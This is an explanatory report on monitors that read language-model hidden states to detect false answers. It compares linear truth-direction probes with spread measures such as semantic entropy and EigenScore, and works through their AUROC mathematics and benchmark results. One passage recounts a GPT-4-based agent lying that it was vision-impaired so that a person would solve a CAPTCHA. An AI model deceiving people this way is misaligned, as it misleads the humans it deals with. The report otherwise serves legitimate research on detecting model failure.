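# Spread and Direction in Hidden States as Signals of Language-Model Failure

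## What is the difference between reading direction and reading spread in a model's activations?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. While producing text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record. Researchers use these recordings to build monitors, which are programs that raise an alarm when an answer is likely to be false, dishonest or harmful. Most monitors read direction, meaning they measure where an activation lies along a learned axis. Fewer read spread, meaning they measure how widely a set of activations scatters or how far the activations move while the model works.

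Spread can distinguish true answers from false ones even when direction doesn't. The two groups may have the same average activation, so that position along an axis doesn't separate them, while the false answers lie much further from that average on either side. Empirically, whether language models show this pattern when they fail depends on which activations the monitor measures and which failure it is meant to catch.

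### Hidden states and truth directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's vector and those of the tokens before it, then adds that update to the token's vector. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) therefore treats the vector at any layer as a running sum of the layers' contributions so far. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and this report uses "activation" to mean the same thing. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a fifty-token answer produces 1,600 hidden states containing about 6.5 million numbers.

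Monitors often read only the hidden state of a prompt's last token. Information in these models flows from earlier tokens to later ones, so this is the only hidden state that can contain information from the whole prompt, and the model produces its next token from it.

A linear probe is a classifier that scores a hidden state h by a weighted sum of its coordinates, w·h + b. The weights w define a direction, and the score gives the hidden state's position along it. To fit a probe, a researcher collects hidden states, labels each one (as true or false, for example), and adjusts w so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use the standard method. They subtract the average training state from each hidden state, take the weighted sum, and apply the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns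 any number z into a probability. This function is always increasing, so it preserves the ranking of inputs. Two hidden states with the same w·h get the same score, however much they differ otherwise.

The best-known result of this method is the truth direction. By 2023, Burns and colleagues had found such a direction without using labels, Li and colleagues had found one using labels, and Azaria and Mitchell had trained a nonlinear classifier to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggested that it had learned something that was only correlated with truth in the training data.

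*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simpler material, consisting of short, uncontroversial statements that place a city in a country or translate a Spanish word, together with their negations. Its simplest probe needs no optimisation. It subtracts the mean hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and so uses only the first moments of the activations. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the true and false statements separated visibly, and probes trained on one topic also worked on others.

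Marks and Tegmark also shifted hidden states along the direction to see whether the model's verdicts changed. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, a difference-of-means direction computed from statements about cities scored 0.85 on statements about Spanish words. A direction fitted by logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33, although the two directions classified the Spanish-word statements about equally well. Evidently, a probe can be accurate without finding the direction the model relies on.

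It is less clear why a network would arrange truth along a line. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) offers one possible explanation, using a toy one-layer transformer. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, a network predicts text better by tracking whether the text so far is true. The toy network memorised individual facts within a few steps and learned to separate true from false linearly only much later.

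### Scoring a detector, and what it should detect

Researchers usually evaluate a monitor by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure. A perfect ranking gives 1, random scores give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is backward. When Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain statements about cities and tested it on the negated versions, the AUROC at layers 4 to 10 was close to 0. The probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but with the labels swapped. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers of the same model.

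AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, but an operator has to pick one. The false-positive rate is the share of non-failures that set off the alarm at that threshold. This rate matters a lot because failures are usually rare. If 100 answers in 10,000 are false, a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate raises 495 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

"Failure" covers at least three things. Confabulation is a fluent false answer that a model gives because it lacks the knowledge, with no aim to mislead. Deception is a statement that the model represents as false and makes anyway. Marks and Tegmark distinguish these two at the start of their paper. Their example of deception, which OpenAI documented, is an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be vision-impaired, after writing in its scratchpad that it should make up an excuse. The third kind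 of failure is misbehaviour set off by an input: a trigger planted during training (a backdoor), a prompt built to get round a model's safety training (a jailbreak), or hostile instructions hidden in a document that the model is processing (a prompt injection).

We have no reason to expect all of these failures to produce the same signal. When a model has no fact to retrieve, its hidden states may scatter because nothing holds them in one place. When it lies, however, it may represent both the truth and the falsehood quite definitely. A strange input might displace the hidden states, moving them somewhere unusual without necessarily scattering them. These are guesses, and even confabulation may not be uniform. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* (2026) separates false answers with no basis in what the model learned from those produced by a misleading association. The baseless answers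 had distinctive hidden states, but the associative answers had hidden states that largely overlapped with those of correct answers, because the model was recalling something in both cases.

### Formulas for spread

Take n hidden states h₁, …, hₙ. Their mean is

μ = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

and their covariance is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

The covariance is a square table whose diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate and whose other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so a monitor needs a summary. The simplest is the total variance, the sum of the diagonal, which equals the average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean.

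Another summary is the log-determinant,

log det C = log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … ,

where the λ's are the variances along the cloud's own principal axes. It tracks the logarithm of the volume that the cloud fills. A cloud stretched far along one axis and nearly flat along the rest can have a large total variance and almost no volume. The log-determinant also has a practical weakness. Fifty hidden states can vary in at most 49 independent directions, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions most of the λ's are exactly zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. Users get round this by adding a small constant to every λ or by squeezing the data into fewer dimensions beforehand, and the resulting score then depends partly on that choice.

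The covariance is a second moment, an average of products of coordinates, taken after subtracting the mean. Some methods skip the subtraction and use the uncentred second moment:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ = C + μμᵀ.

The values 2, 2, 2 have zero variance, but their uncentred second moment is 4. A score based on the uncentred second moment M can therefore rise because the whole group has moved, even if its spread hasn't changed.

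A linear probe can also use covariance. When the test data resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark multiply their difference of means by the inverse covariance matrix, C⁻¹, which tilts the probe away from directions in which the hidden states vary for unrelated reasons. Spread helps to choose the probe's direction, but the probe still returns a position along that direction for each input.

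Path length adds up the distances between successive hidden states:

L = ‖h₂ − h₁‖ + ‖h₃ − h₂‖ + … + ‖hₙ − hₙ₋₁‖.

Path length L, unlike variance, depends on the order of the values. The sequences 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 contain the same values, so both have mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, but their path lengths are 3 and 1. When the path runs through the layers, each step is the update that one layer adds, and L is the sum of those updates' sizes.

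Because L is a sum, it tends to grow with the number of steps, so a path over tokens will usually be longer for a longer answer. This matters because response length is often related to errors. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested how well response length alone identifies wrong answers from three reasoning models on four benchmarks. It reached an AUROC of 0.686, about as good as several purpose-built methods, but fell to 0.524 among responses of similar length. If path length isn't divided by the number of steps, much of its success at detecting errors may also come from response length.

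### Four sets of hidden states

All these formulas start from n hidden states, and what they measure depends on which states are used. The states can come from different tokens at a single layer, so a fifty-token answer gives fifty hidden states, and their scatter shows how much the representation varies over the answer. They can also come from different layers at a single token. Llama-3.1-8B then gives 32 hidden states, and their scatter or path describes how the model arrived at its prediction for that token.

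Spread can also be measured across sampled answers. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so an operator can ask the same question ten times and compare the answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the capital of France. A model that has learned the fact should answer Paris every time, while one that hasn't might answer Naples, Rome and Berlin. The operator can measure this spread in the hidden states or in the answers' meanings, but the model has to generate several answers where the user wanted one.

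Spread can be measured for a single input over tokens, layers or sampled answers, but spread over prompts requires many inputs. In *Confident confabulation is a variance signal, not a direction*, Hendricks reports that across about 124 prompts, the average internal response to confident confabulation was statistically indistinguishable from the response to truth, but the responses to confabulation varied more. That variance is a property of the whole set of prompts, so a monitor can't compute it for one new prompt, which provides only one value.

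What a single input does have is its own deviation from a centre that someone worked out beforehand. The plain version is the distance ‖h − μ‖. The Mahalanobis distance,

√((h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)),

measures the same deviation in units of the reference data's own variation, so that a step counts for more in a direction where ordinary inputs hardly vary. Here μ and C come from the reference data, and if the failures have a different centre of their own, their distances mix displacement with spread. Suppose that they do share the centre. The variance of a group is then the average of its members' squared deviations, and members of the wider group do tend to lie further out. But a tendency in a group may be worth rather little when the monitor has to judge one case.

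### What a linear threshold misses

Suppose a coordinate of the hidden state is −1 or +1 when an answer is true and −3 or +3 when it is false, with either sign equally likely. Both groups average zero. Ranking answers by the coordinate gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and even the best single threshold, such as one between 1 and 3, misclassifies the false answers at −3. Squaring the coordinate gives 1 for true answers and 9 for false ones, so any threshold between those values separates them perfectly.

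The four values −3, −1, 1 and 3 can encode two independent facts on one axis, one in the sign and the other in the absolute value. A linear probe recovers the sign but does not reveal that the absolute value also carries information.

The average of a linear score w·h over a group is w·μ, so it depends only on the group's mean μ. The average of a quadratic score hᵀAh, which adds up squares and products of coordinates with weights A, depends only on the group's uncentred second moment. If two groups have the same mean, every linear probe has the same average score on both, and quadratic scores are the simplest ones that can tell the groups apart on average.

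Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, reach the same step by a different argument. Two models can produce identical outputs from hidden states that differ by an invertible linear map plus a shift, so they ask which families of simple probes stay the same under any such change of coordinates. They prove that the only such families are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-1 family, and the next family has degree 2. A full degree-2 probe on 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million weights, against 4,097 for a linear one, so Lee and Kondor mostly use a smaller version that multiplies two weighted sums. On a task that depended on agreement between tokens, this version beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC across several sizes of the Pythia model. Covariance probes, which give a classifier the products of coordinates as input, also belong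 to the degree-2 family.

Networks sometimes store information by size. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to memorise a sequence and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, encoded each token's place in the sequence by the magnitude of its vector. These magnitudes formed nested shells, like an onion's, and any single direction crosses several of them. Networks with 128 units or more also learned ordinary linear codes. The result shows that magnitude codes can exist, but only in a toy setting, and the appearance of linear codes in the larger networks is, if anything, encouraging for linear probes on large models.

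A failed linear probe is poor evidence that a linear representation is absent. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that a linear probe can fail on a linear code with many overlapping features. It also argues that a probe can succeed on a mostly nonlinear representation, where the probe's direction is one readout among many.

### How much a variance ratio is worth

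The ±1 and ±3 example is unrealistically easy because squaring the coordinate separates the two groups completely, whereas real measurements overlap heavily. In a more realistic example, the coordinate follows a Gaussian with mean zero in both groups, with variance σ₀² for non-failures and σ₁² for failures. The variance ratio is R = σ₁²/σ₀². By symmetry, the raw coordinate has an AUROC of 0.5 for any R, so the natural score is its absolute value.

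Write the two draws as σ₀Z₀ and σ₁Z₁, where Z₀ and Z₁ are independent standard Gaussians. The failure outranks the non-failure when σ₁|Z₁| > σ₀|Z₀|, that is, when |Z₀|/|Z₁| < √R. Now plot Z₁ on the horizontal axis and Z₀ on the vertical. The distribution of the point is perfectly round, so every angle is equally likely, and the condition holds when the point lies within an angle of arctan √R of the horizontal axis. Each quadrant spans an angle of π/2. Hence

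AUROC = (2/π) arctan √R.

With equal variances, the formula gives 0.5, as it should. A variance ratio of 1.73 gives 0.59, and a ratio of 7, which would look dramatic in a bar chart, gives 0.77. To reach 0.9, the failures would need about 40 times the variance of the non-failures.

With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, a monitor with a ratio of R = 7 catches 46% of failures, and one with R = 1.73 catches 14%. In the earlier batch of 10,000 answers, 100 of them false, the R = 7 monitor would raise 541 alarms, and 46 of those would be for false answers.

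A modest shift in the mean can separate two classes as well as a large difference in variance. If two Gaussians have the same variance and their centres lie d standard deviations apart, position along the axis gives an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) measured d between 1.2 and 1.6 along the line joining the average factual and the average hallucinated state, in experiments on three models and three datasets. Hendricks's equal means therefore do not hold in every case. For Gaussian data, those values of d correspond to an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.87. A difference in variance alone would need a ratio between roughly 10 and 24 to do as well from one value. In the same experiments, removing that direction from the hidden states lowered detection to 0.499, which is chance.

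The picture changes when one input supplies many values. Suppose that it supplies n independent ones, each with the variance of its group, and the monitor adds up their squares. Then

AUROC = P(F(n,n) < R),

where F(n,n) is the ratio of two independent averages, each taken over n squared standard Gaussians. For n = 1 this reduces to the arctangent formula. At n = 10 a ratio of 7 gives 0.998 and even a ratio of 1.73 gives 0.80. (A monitor that has to estimate the centre from the same ten values loses one of them, and the relevant distribution is F(9,9).) This is the real attraction of spread over tokens, layers or sampled answers. A modest ratio, too weak to be useful from one number, becomes a good detector once there are ten independent looks at it.

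Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context and have similar hidden states, so their values are unlikely to be independent. In a simple model where the correlation between values k tokens apart is ρᵏ, n values estimate a variance about as precisely as n(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²) independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, a hundred tokens are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

In the extreme case, each prompt shifts all its tokens by the same amount, and failures differ from successes only in how large those shifts tend to be. Additional tokens then provide no new information, so an R of 7 gives 0.77 however long the answer is. A variance ratio measured across prompts therefore cannot be used in the formula with n set to the number of tokens. That requires a ratio measured across the tokens within each answer.

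### How spread can turn into a direction

The contrast between the two readings is not absolute, because a network can turn magnitude in one layer into position along a direction in the next. Suppose a coordinate x is ±1 in one group and ±3 in the other. A rectified linear unit, a standard artificial neuron, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so the outputs of two such units, one given x and the other −x, add up to |x|. In the next layer, that sum can be a coordinate with the value 1 or 3, and a linear probe can separate the groups with a cut at 2.

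Similarly, information about how much ten sampled answers would vary can be available before the model writes any of them, because the same network computes the probabilities for all ten from the same prompt. This is true even though the model has no access to the other nine answers when it writes one.

Kossen and colleagues tested whether this information lies along a direction. For each question, they stored one hidden state, sampled ten answers, and computed the semantic entropy of the answers, which is the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. It is low when the samples agree and high when they differ in meaning. They then trained a linear probe to predict from the hidden state whether the entropy was high or low. The probe's AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95 depending on the model and dataset, and only slightly lower when the hidden state came from the last token of the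 question, before the answer began. These figures measure how well the probe predicts disagreement among the samples, rather than error.

Another test makes it less likely that the probe had only learned which questions look hard. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had included no such passages.

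Models also appear to use a direction of this kind. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They averaged the hidden states of 25 questions the model had answered correctly with high confidence, then subtracted the average for 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They added the resulting vector to the hidden states on new questions to push the model towards high confidence, or subtracted it to push the model towards low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence.

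Braun and colleagues show that finding such directions need not involve labelled failures. They start from lists of words for doubt and for certainty, trace through the network which direction in a middle layer promotes each word, and subtract the certainty directions from the doubt ones. This gives four axes, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. One formula then combines a hidden state's positions along the four axes, which makes the result an untrained score in the sense that nobody fitted it to examples of right and wrong answers. (Whether a score reads direction or spread, and whether anyone trained it on failures, are separate matters: a log-determinant is untrained as well, and a degree-2 probe is trained.)

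Among responses of similar length, this score, computed from the single hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.663 on Gemma 4, 0.667 on Qwen3.5 and 0.676 on Magistral 1.1. Semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers, had AUROCs of 0.658, 0.686 and 0.635. Neither is a strong detector, but position in one hidden state did about as well as disagreement among the ten answers. A linear probe that detects confabulation may therefore be using a direction that encodes how much the model's answers would vary, so spread could still be informative even when such a probe succeeds.

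## Does disagreement among sampled answers reveal confabulation?

When a language model has no fact to retrieve, its answer may depend almost entirely on the random numbers used to pick each token. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed could have produced a different claim. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered correctly with KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly with KRAS G12D.

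Under that definition, disagreement among sampled answers reveals confabulation almost automatically. It is less obvious how many of a model's false answers are arbitrary, and whether finding them is worth the compute that sampling requires.

### Semantic entropy

Sampled answers can mean the same thing in different words, so counting distinct strings overstates the disagreement. Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording in three steps.

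First, Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1. (Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and values near zero almost always give the most probable token.) Next, they sort the answers into clusters with the same meaning. Two answers share a cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match. A second language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, judges entailment. The procedure compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster and opens a new cluster if none matches. The last step is to compute the entropy over the clusters,

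H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the probability of cluster c. The standard version estimates p_c from the model's token probabilities. A discrete version uses the share of the samples that fall in the cluster, which works about as well and needs nothing but the text.

Suppose that a model gives ten differently worded answers to a question about the capital of Australia. Six name Canberra, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

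H = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90.

The entropy over meanings would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if each meant something different. The entropy over exact strings would be 2.30 whenever all ten answers were worded differently, even if they all named Canberra.

The score would still be 0.90 if six answers named Sydney and three named Canberra. It is also computed per question, not per answer, so a user who received "Melbourne" gets the same warning as one who received "Canberra".

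Errors in the clustering step carry over to the score. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B correctly answered 1 October 1998. But some samples gave the full date and others only the year, so the procedure put them in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the correct answer as a confabulation. One remedy is kernel language entropy, which *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes as replacing the hard clusters with graded similarities between answers.

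### How many errors are arbitrary?

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions drawn from trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and school arithmetic. They left out the source passages that come with some questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question they also generated one answer at a temperature of 0.1 and graded it, then measured how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones.

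Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Entropy over the token sequences, which ignores meaning, averaged 0.691. P(True), which prompts the model with its own sampled answers to predict whether the main one is true, averaged 0.698. A logistic regression trained on the final hidden state to predict correctness averaged 0.687.

To apply semantic entropy to longer texts, the researchers first split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers per question and computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. Semantic entropy again had a higher AUROC than asking the model about its own claims.

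Farquhar and colleagues conclude that confabulations are a principal category of error because a method that detects only arbitrary errors did better than a trained logistic regression classifier, which can in principle detect any kind. This argument is weak, since the classifier had only 400 training questions per dataset and may have been poor.

The AUROC itself gives firmer evidence. When all the samples agree, semantic entropy is 0, its lowest possible value, so a unanimous error can at best tie with a correct answer, and a tie counts as half. If a share q of the errors is unanimous, then

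AUROC ≤ 1 − q/2.

An average AUROC of 0.790 therefore means that, on average, at most 42% of the errors were unanimous. In the rest, the model's ten answers had at least two different meanings. This supports the view that many of these 2023-era models' errors were arbitrary, though some disagreement doesn't prove that the model was merely guessing.

### EigenScore

Semantic entropy measures spread in the text. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measure it in the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers, which removes the need for a second model to judge meaning. They sample K = 10 answers and represent each one by the hidden state of its last token in the middle layer. These hidden states become the columns of a matrix Z, and from it they compute

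Σ = ZᵀJZ and E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI).

The matrix J subtracts the average of each hidden state's coordinates from every coordinate in that state. Σ is a ten-by-ten matrix of dot products between the answers' centered hidden states, I is the identity matrix, and E is the EigenScore. The constant α = 0.001 keeps the determinant above zero when answers have identical hidden states.

The log-determinant appears because of a fact about Gaussian distributions. If hidden states h in d dimensions follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C, then

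−ln f(h) = ½ ln det C + (d/2) ln 2π + ½ (h − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(h − μ),

where f is the density. Differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of ordinary entropy, is the average of this quantity. The last term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, whose average is d, so

entropy = ½ ln det C + (d/2)(ln 2π + 1).

Everything except det C is fixed, and ranking questions by log det C therefore ranks them by entropy.

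EigenScore only approximates this. Ten answers are far too few to show whether hidden states with thousands of coordinates are Gaussian. Σ also isn't quite a covariance across answers, because J centres each hidden state over its own coordinates and doesn't subtract the mean hidden state across answers. The nonzero eigenvalues of Σ are K times those of the uncentred second moment M, so the score reflects the location of the hidden states as well as their spread.

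Two answers are enough to see how the score behaves. Suppose that after the subtraction both hidden states have length 1, and that the cosine of the angle between them is c. Then Σ has ones on the diagonal and c elsewhere, its eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, and

E = ½ log₁₀[(1 + c + α)(1 − c + α)].

The logarithm is to base 10 because that reproduces the published scores. For identical answers, c = 1 and E = −1.35, the minimum, which depends on α. The score is −0.83 at c = 0.99, −0.36 at c = 0.9, and 0 at c = 0. The small drop in c from 1 to 0.99 therefore produces more than a third of the total rise in the score between full agreement and none. Doubling the length of both hidden-state vectors also raises the score, by about 0.6 at c = 0.9, even though the answers agree as much as before.

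This sensitivity matters in practice because a change of wording can produce a tiny difference. In one of Chen and colleagues' worked cases, LLaMA-7B gave ten answers to a question about where the body best absorbs iron. Five named the small intestine, but the ten answers contained seven different strings, and Σ had exactly seven eigenvalues above the floor of 0.001. EigenScore was −1.40, above the alarm threshold of −1.74.

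Chen and colleagues counted that alarm as a success. They had graded the model's main answer, "in the small intestine", as a hallucination because the reference answer was "in the duodenum", the first part of the small intestine.

### What happened under better grading

Chen and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.765 and 0.827 for LLaMA-7B on four question sets, beating the other methods on three of them. They graded answers automatically, by overlap with a reference answer or by embedding similarity. Overlap measures such as ROUGE penalise long answers because they contain many words that the reference lacks.

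*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced ROUGE with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, after finding that the judge agreed with human raters much more often. The test covered Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question sets, with ten samples per question. EigenScore's average AUROC fell from 0.763 to 0.686 on Llama and from 0.817 to 0.656 on Mistral. Semantic entropy was less affected, rising from 0.751 to 0.760 on Llama and falling from 0.782 to 0.712 on Mistral.

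Length probably explains much of EigenScore's fall. Its correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it had benefited from a grading method that also penalised long answers. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of the ten samples alone had an AUROC of 0.721 on Llama and 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.747 and 0.694 for EigenScore. Semantic entropy was slightly better than length on both models, at 0.773 and 0.732.

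### Cheaper ways to estimate disagreement

Generating five to ten answers takes roughly five to ten times as much computation as generating one, although the samples can share the work of reading the prompt. Semantic entropy also requires entailment judgements. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all have the same meaning and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison made in both directions. EigenScore doesn't need these judgements, and Chen and colleagues found that computing it took 0.06 seconds per question, including their adjustment to the hidden states.

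Sampling only from a small model reduces computation. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) does this to decide which questions to pass to a larger model. In its worked example, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model answered a multiple-choice question with D, which was wrong, and showed almost no token-level uncertainty. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits, and the larger model answered correctly. Five draws from a distribution with nearly all its probability on D would rarely vary that much, so the samples presumably came from a more random setting. The disagreement a monitor measures therefore depends partly on how it samples.

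The semantic entropy probe of Kossen and colleagues uses only one hidden state, so it needs no sampling after training. To create the training labels, they divide entropy scores into high and low at the threshold that minimises the squared deviations within the two groups. Training requires questions and sampled answers but no answer key, so the probe is a classifier trained without labelled failures.

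Kossen and colleagues compared these probes with linear probes trained directly on correctness. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two kinds detected wrong answers about equally well, with average gaps ranging from 2.0 points of AUROC in favour of the correctness probes to 2.8 in favour of the entropy probes. Kossen and colleagues then trained both kinds on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. The entropy probes did better in all six settings, by 2.2 to 10.5 points, though they did worse than full sampling.

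A likely reason is that entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on facts outside it. A correctness probe can do well on familiar questions by recognising topics on which the model is usually wrong, but this shortcut won't help on new topics. Entropy probes can take shortcuts too. On the biomedical questions, the probe for Llama-2-7B predicted entropy very well even from early layers, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognise yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings.

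### A common benchmark

The studies so far used different models, prompts, numbers of samples and grading methods, so their AUROCs aren't directly comparable. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same model answers, with five samples per question and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The table gives average AUROCs over their question-answering datasets. Perplexity, included for comparison, needs only one answer and measures how improbable that answer's tokens were.

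| Model | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | Semantic entropy probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.625 | 0.620 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.712 | 0.660 | 0.645 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.666 | 0.590 | 0.594 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.672 | 0.587 | 0.598 | 0.729 |

Both spread scores did worse than perplexity on every model. A classifier trained on correctness did better still, at 0.74 to 0.81.

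For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy's 0.625 is also far below the 0.760 that *The Illusion of Progress* reports for the same model. This might be because the benchmark's average includes multiple-choice and reading-comprehension questions, and because the benchmark uses five samples instead of ten. Five samples allow only seven combinations of cluster sizes, so discrete semantic entropy can take only seven values and many answers tie.

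Semantic entropy did not use all the information in the samples. SelfCheckGPT, an older method that checks whether the other samples support or contradict the main answer, scored 0.626 to 0.737 with the same five samples, beating semantic entropy on all four models. In the Canberra example, it would rate "Melbourne" as more suspect than "Canberra", whereas semantic entropy gives both answers 0.90.

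On three of the four models, the semantic entropy probe detected errors better than the sampled entropy it was trained to predict. Entropy computed from five samples is noisy, and training a probe on many questions averages out much of that noise. The probe may also pick up signs of difficulty that go with both high entropy and error. Kossen and colleagues had used ten samples and found that sampled entropy detected errors better than the probe.

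### Errors that repeat

Chen and colleagues also report a case in which they asked LLaMA-7B who had won the most Stanley Cups, and every sample named the Detroit Red Wings instead of the Montreal Canadiens. The EigenScore was −2.63, the same as for a question on which every sample was correct. Semantic entropy would be 0 in both cases. The general reason, given in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), is that semantic entropy depends only on the model's own output distribution. If a model is as consistent about a falsehood as about a fact, no number of samples will distinguish the two.

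Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and say their method is not meant to detect consistent errors. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce it by clipping extreme values in the hidden states, which they believed made the model overconfident. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the effect by testing the two kinds of error separately. They called an error self-consistent if all fifteen samples had the same meaning as the model's main answer. On test sets whose only errors were inconsistent, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models and two datasets. When the only errors were self-consistent, the AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54. This roughly matches the bound above, which limits the AUROC to 0.5 when q = 1. Two values slightly exceed 0.5, which is possible because the scores used ten samples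 and the selection used fifteen. Classifiers trained on hidden states also lost accuracy, but much less.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The share of errors that sampling can detect is therefore smaller in larger models.

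Tan and colleagues' counts of self-consistent errors depend on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, each a single token. At temperature 1, ten samples all give the more probable answer 35% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds of that answer, from 9 to 81, so all ten samples give it 88% of the time. *HACK* (2025) reports the same tendency in Mistral models, which produced more high-certainty hallucinations at 0.5 than at 1. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent would probably show disagreement at a higher temperature.

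Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to make the problem worse. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models 22,267 factual questions before and after this stage and counted the wrong answers whose average token probability was at least 0.95. The count rose by factors of 10 to 35 across the five models, and for Qwen3-8B it went from 50 to 1,768. When they resampled the post-trained models' confident errors ten times, the same false answer came back every time for 68.4% of them.

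Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on the base models to 0.51 on the post-trained ones. The 0.51 can't hold for post-trained models in general, because the original AUROC of 0.790 came from six chat models. It more likely describes confident errors, since Huang and colleagues drew their repeated samples from those. By their counts, confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of the post-trained models' wrong answers.

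Other measurements vary with the questions asked. On TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). On ordinary trivia, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that all three further samples supported the wrong answer in four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by Claude Sonnet. These counts are too small for a reliable rate. Misconceptions in the training data can't be the only cause of such errors, since *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found models giving false answers with high certainty even when they had the correct knowledge.

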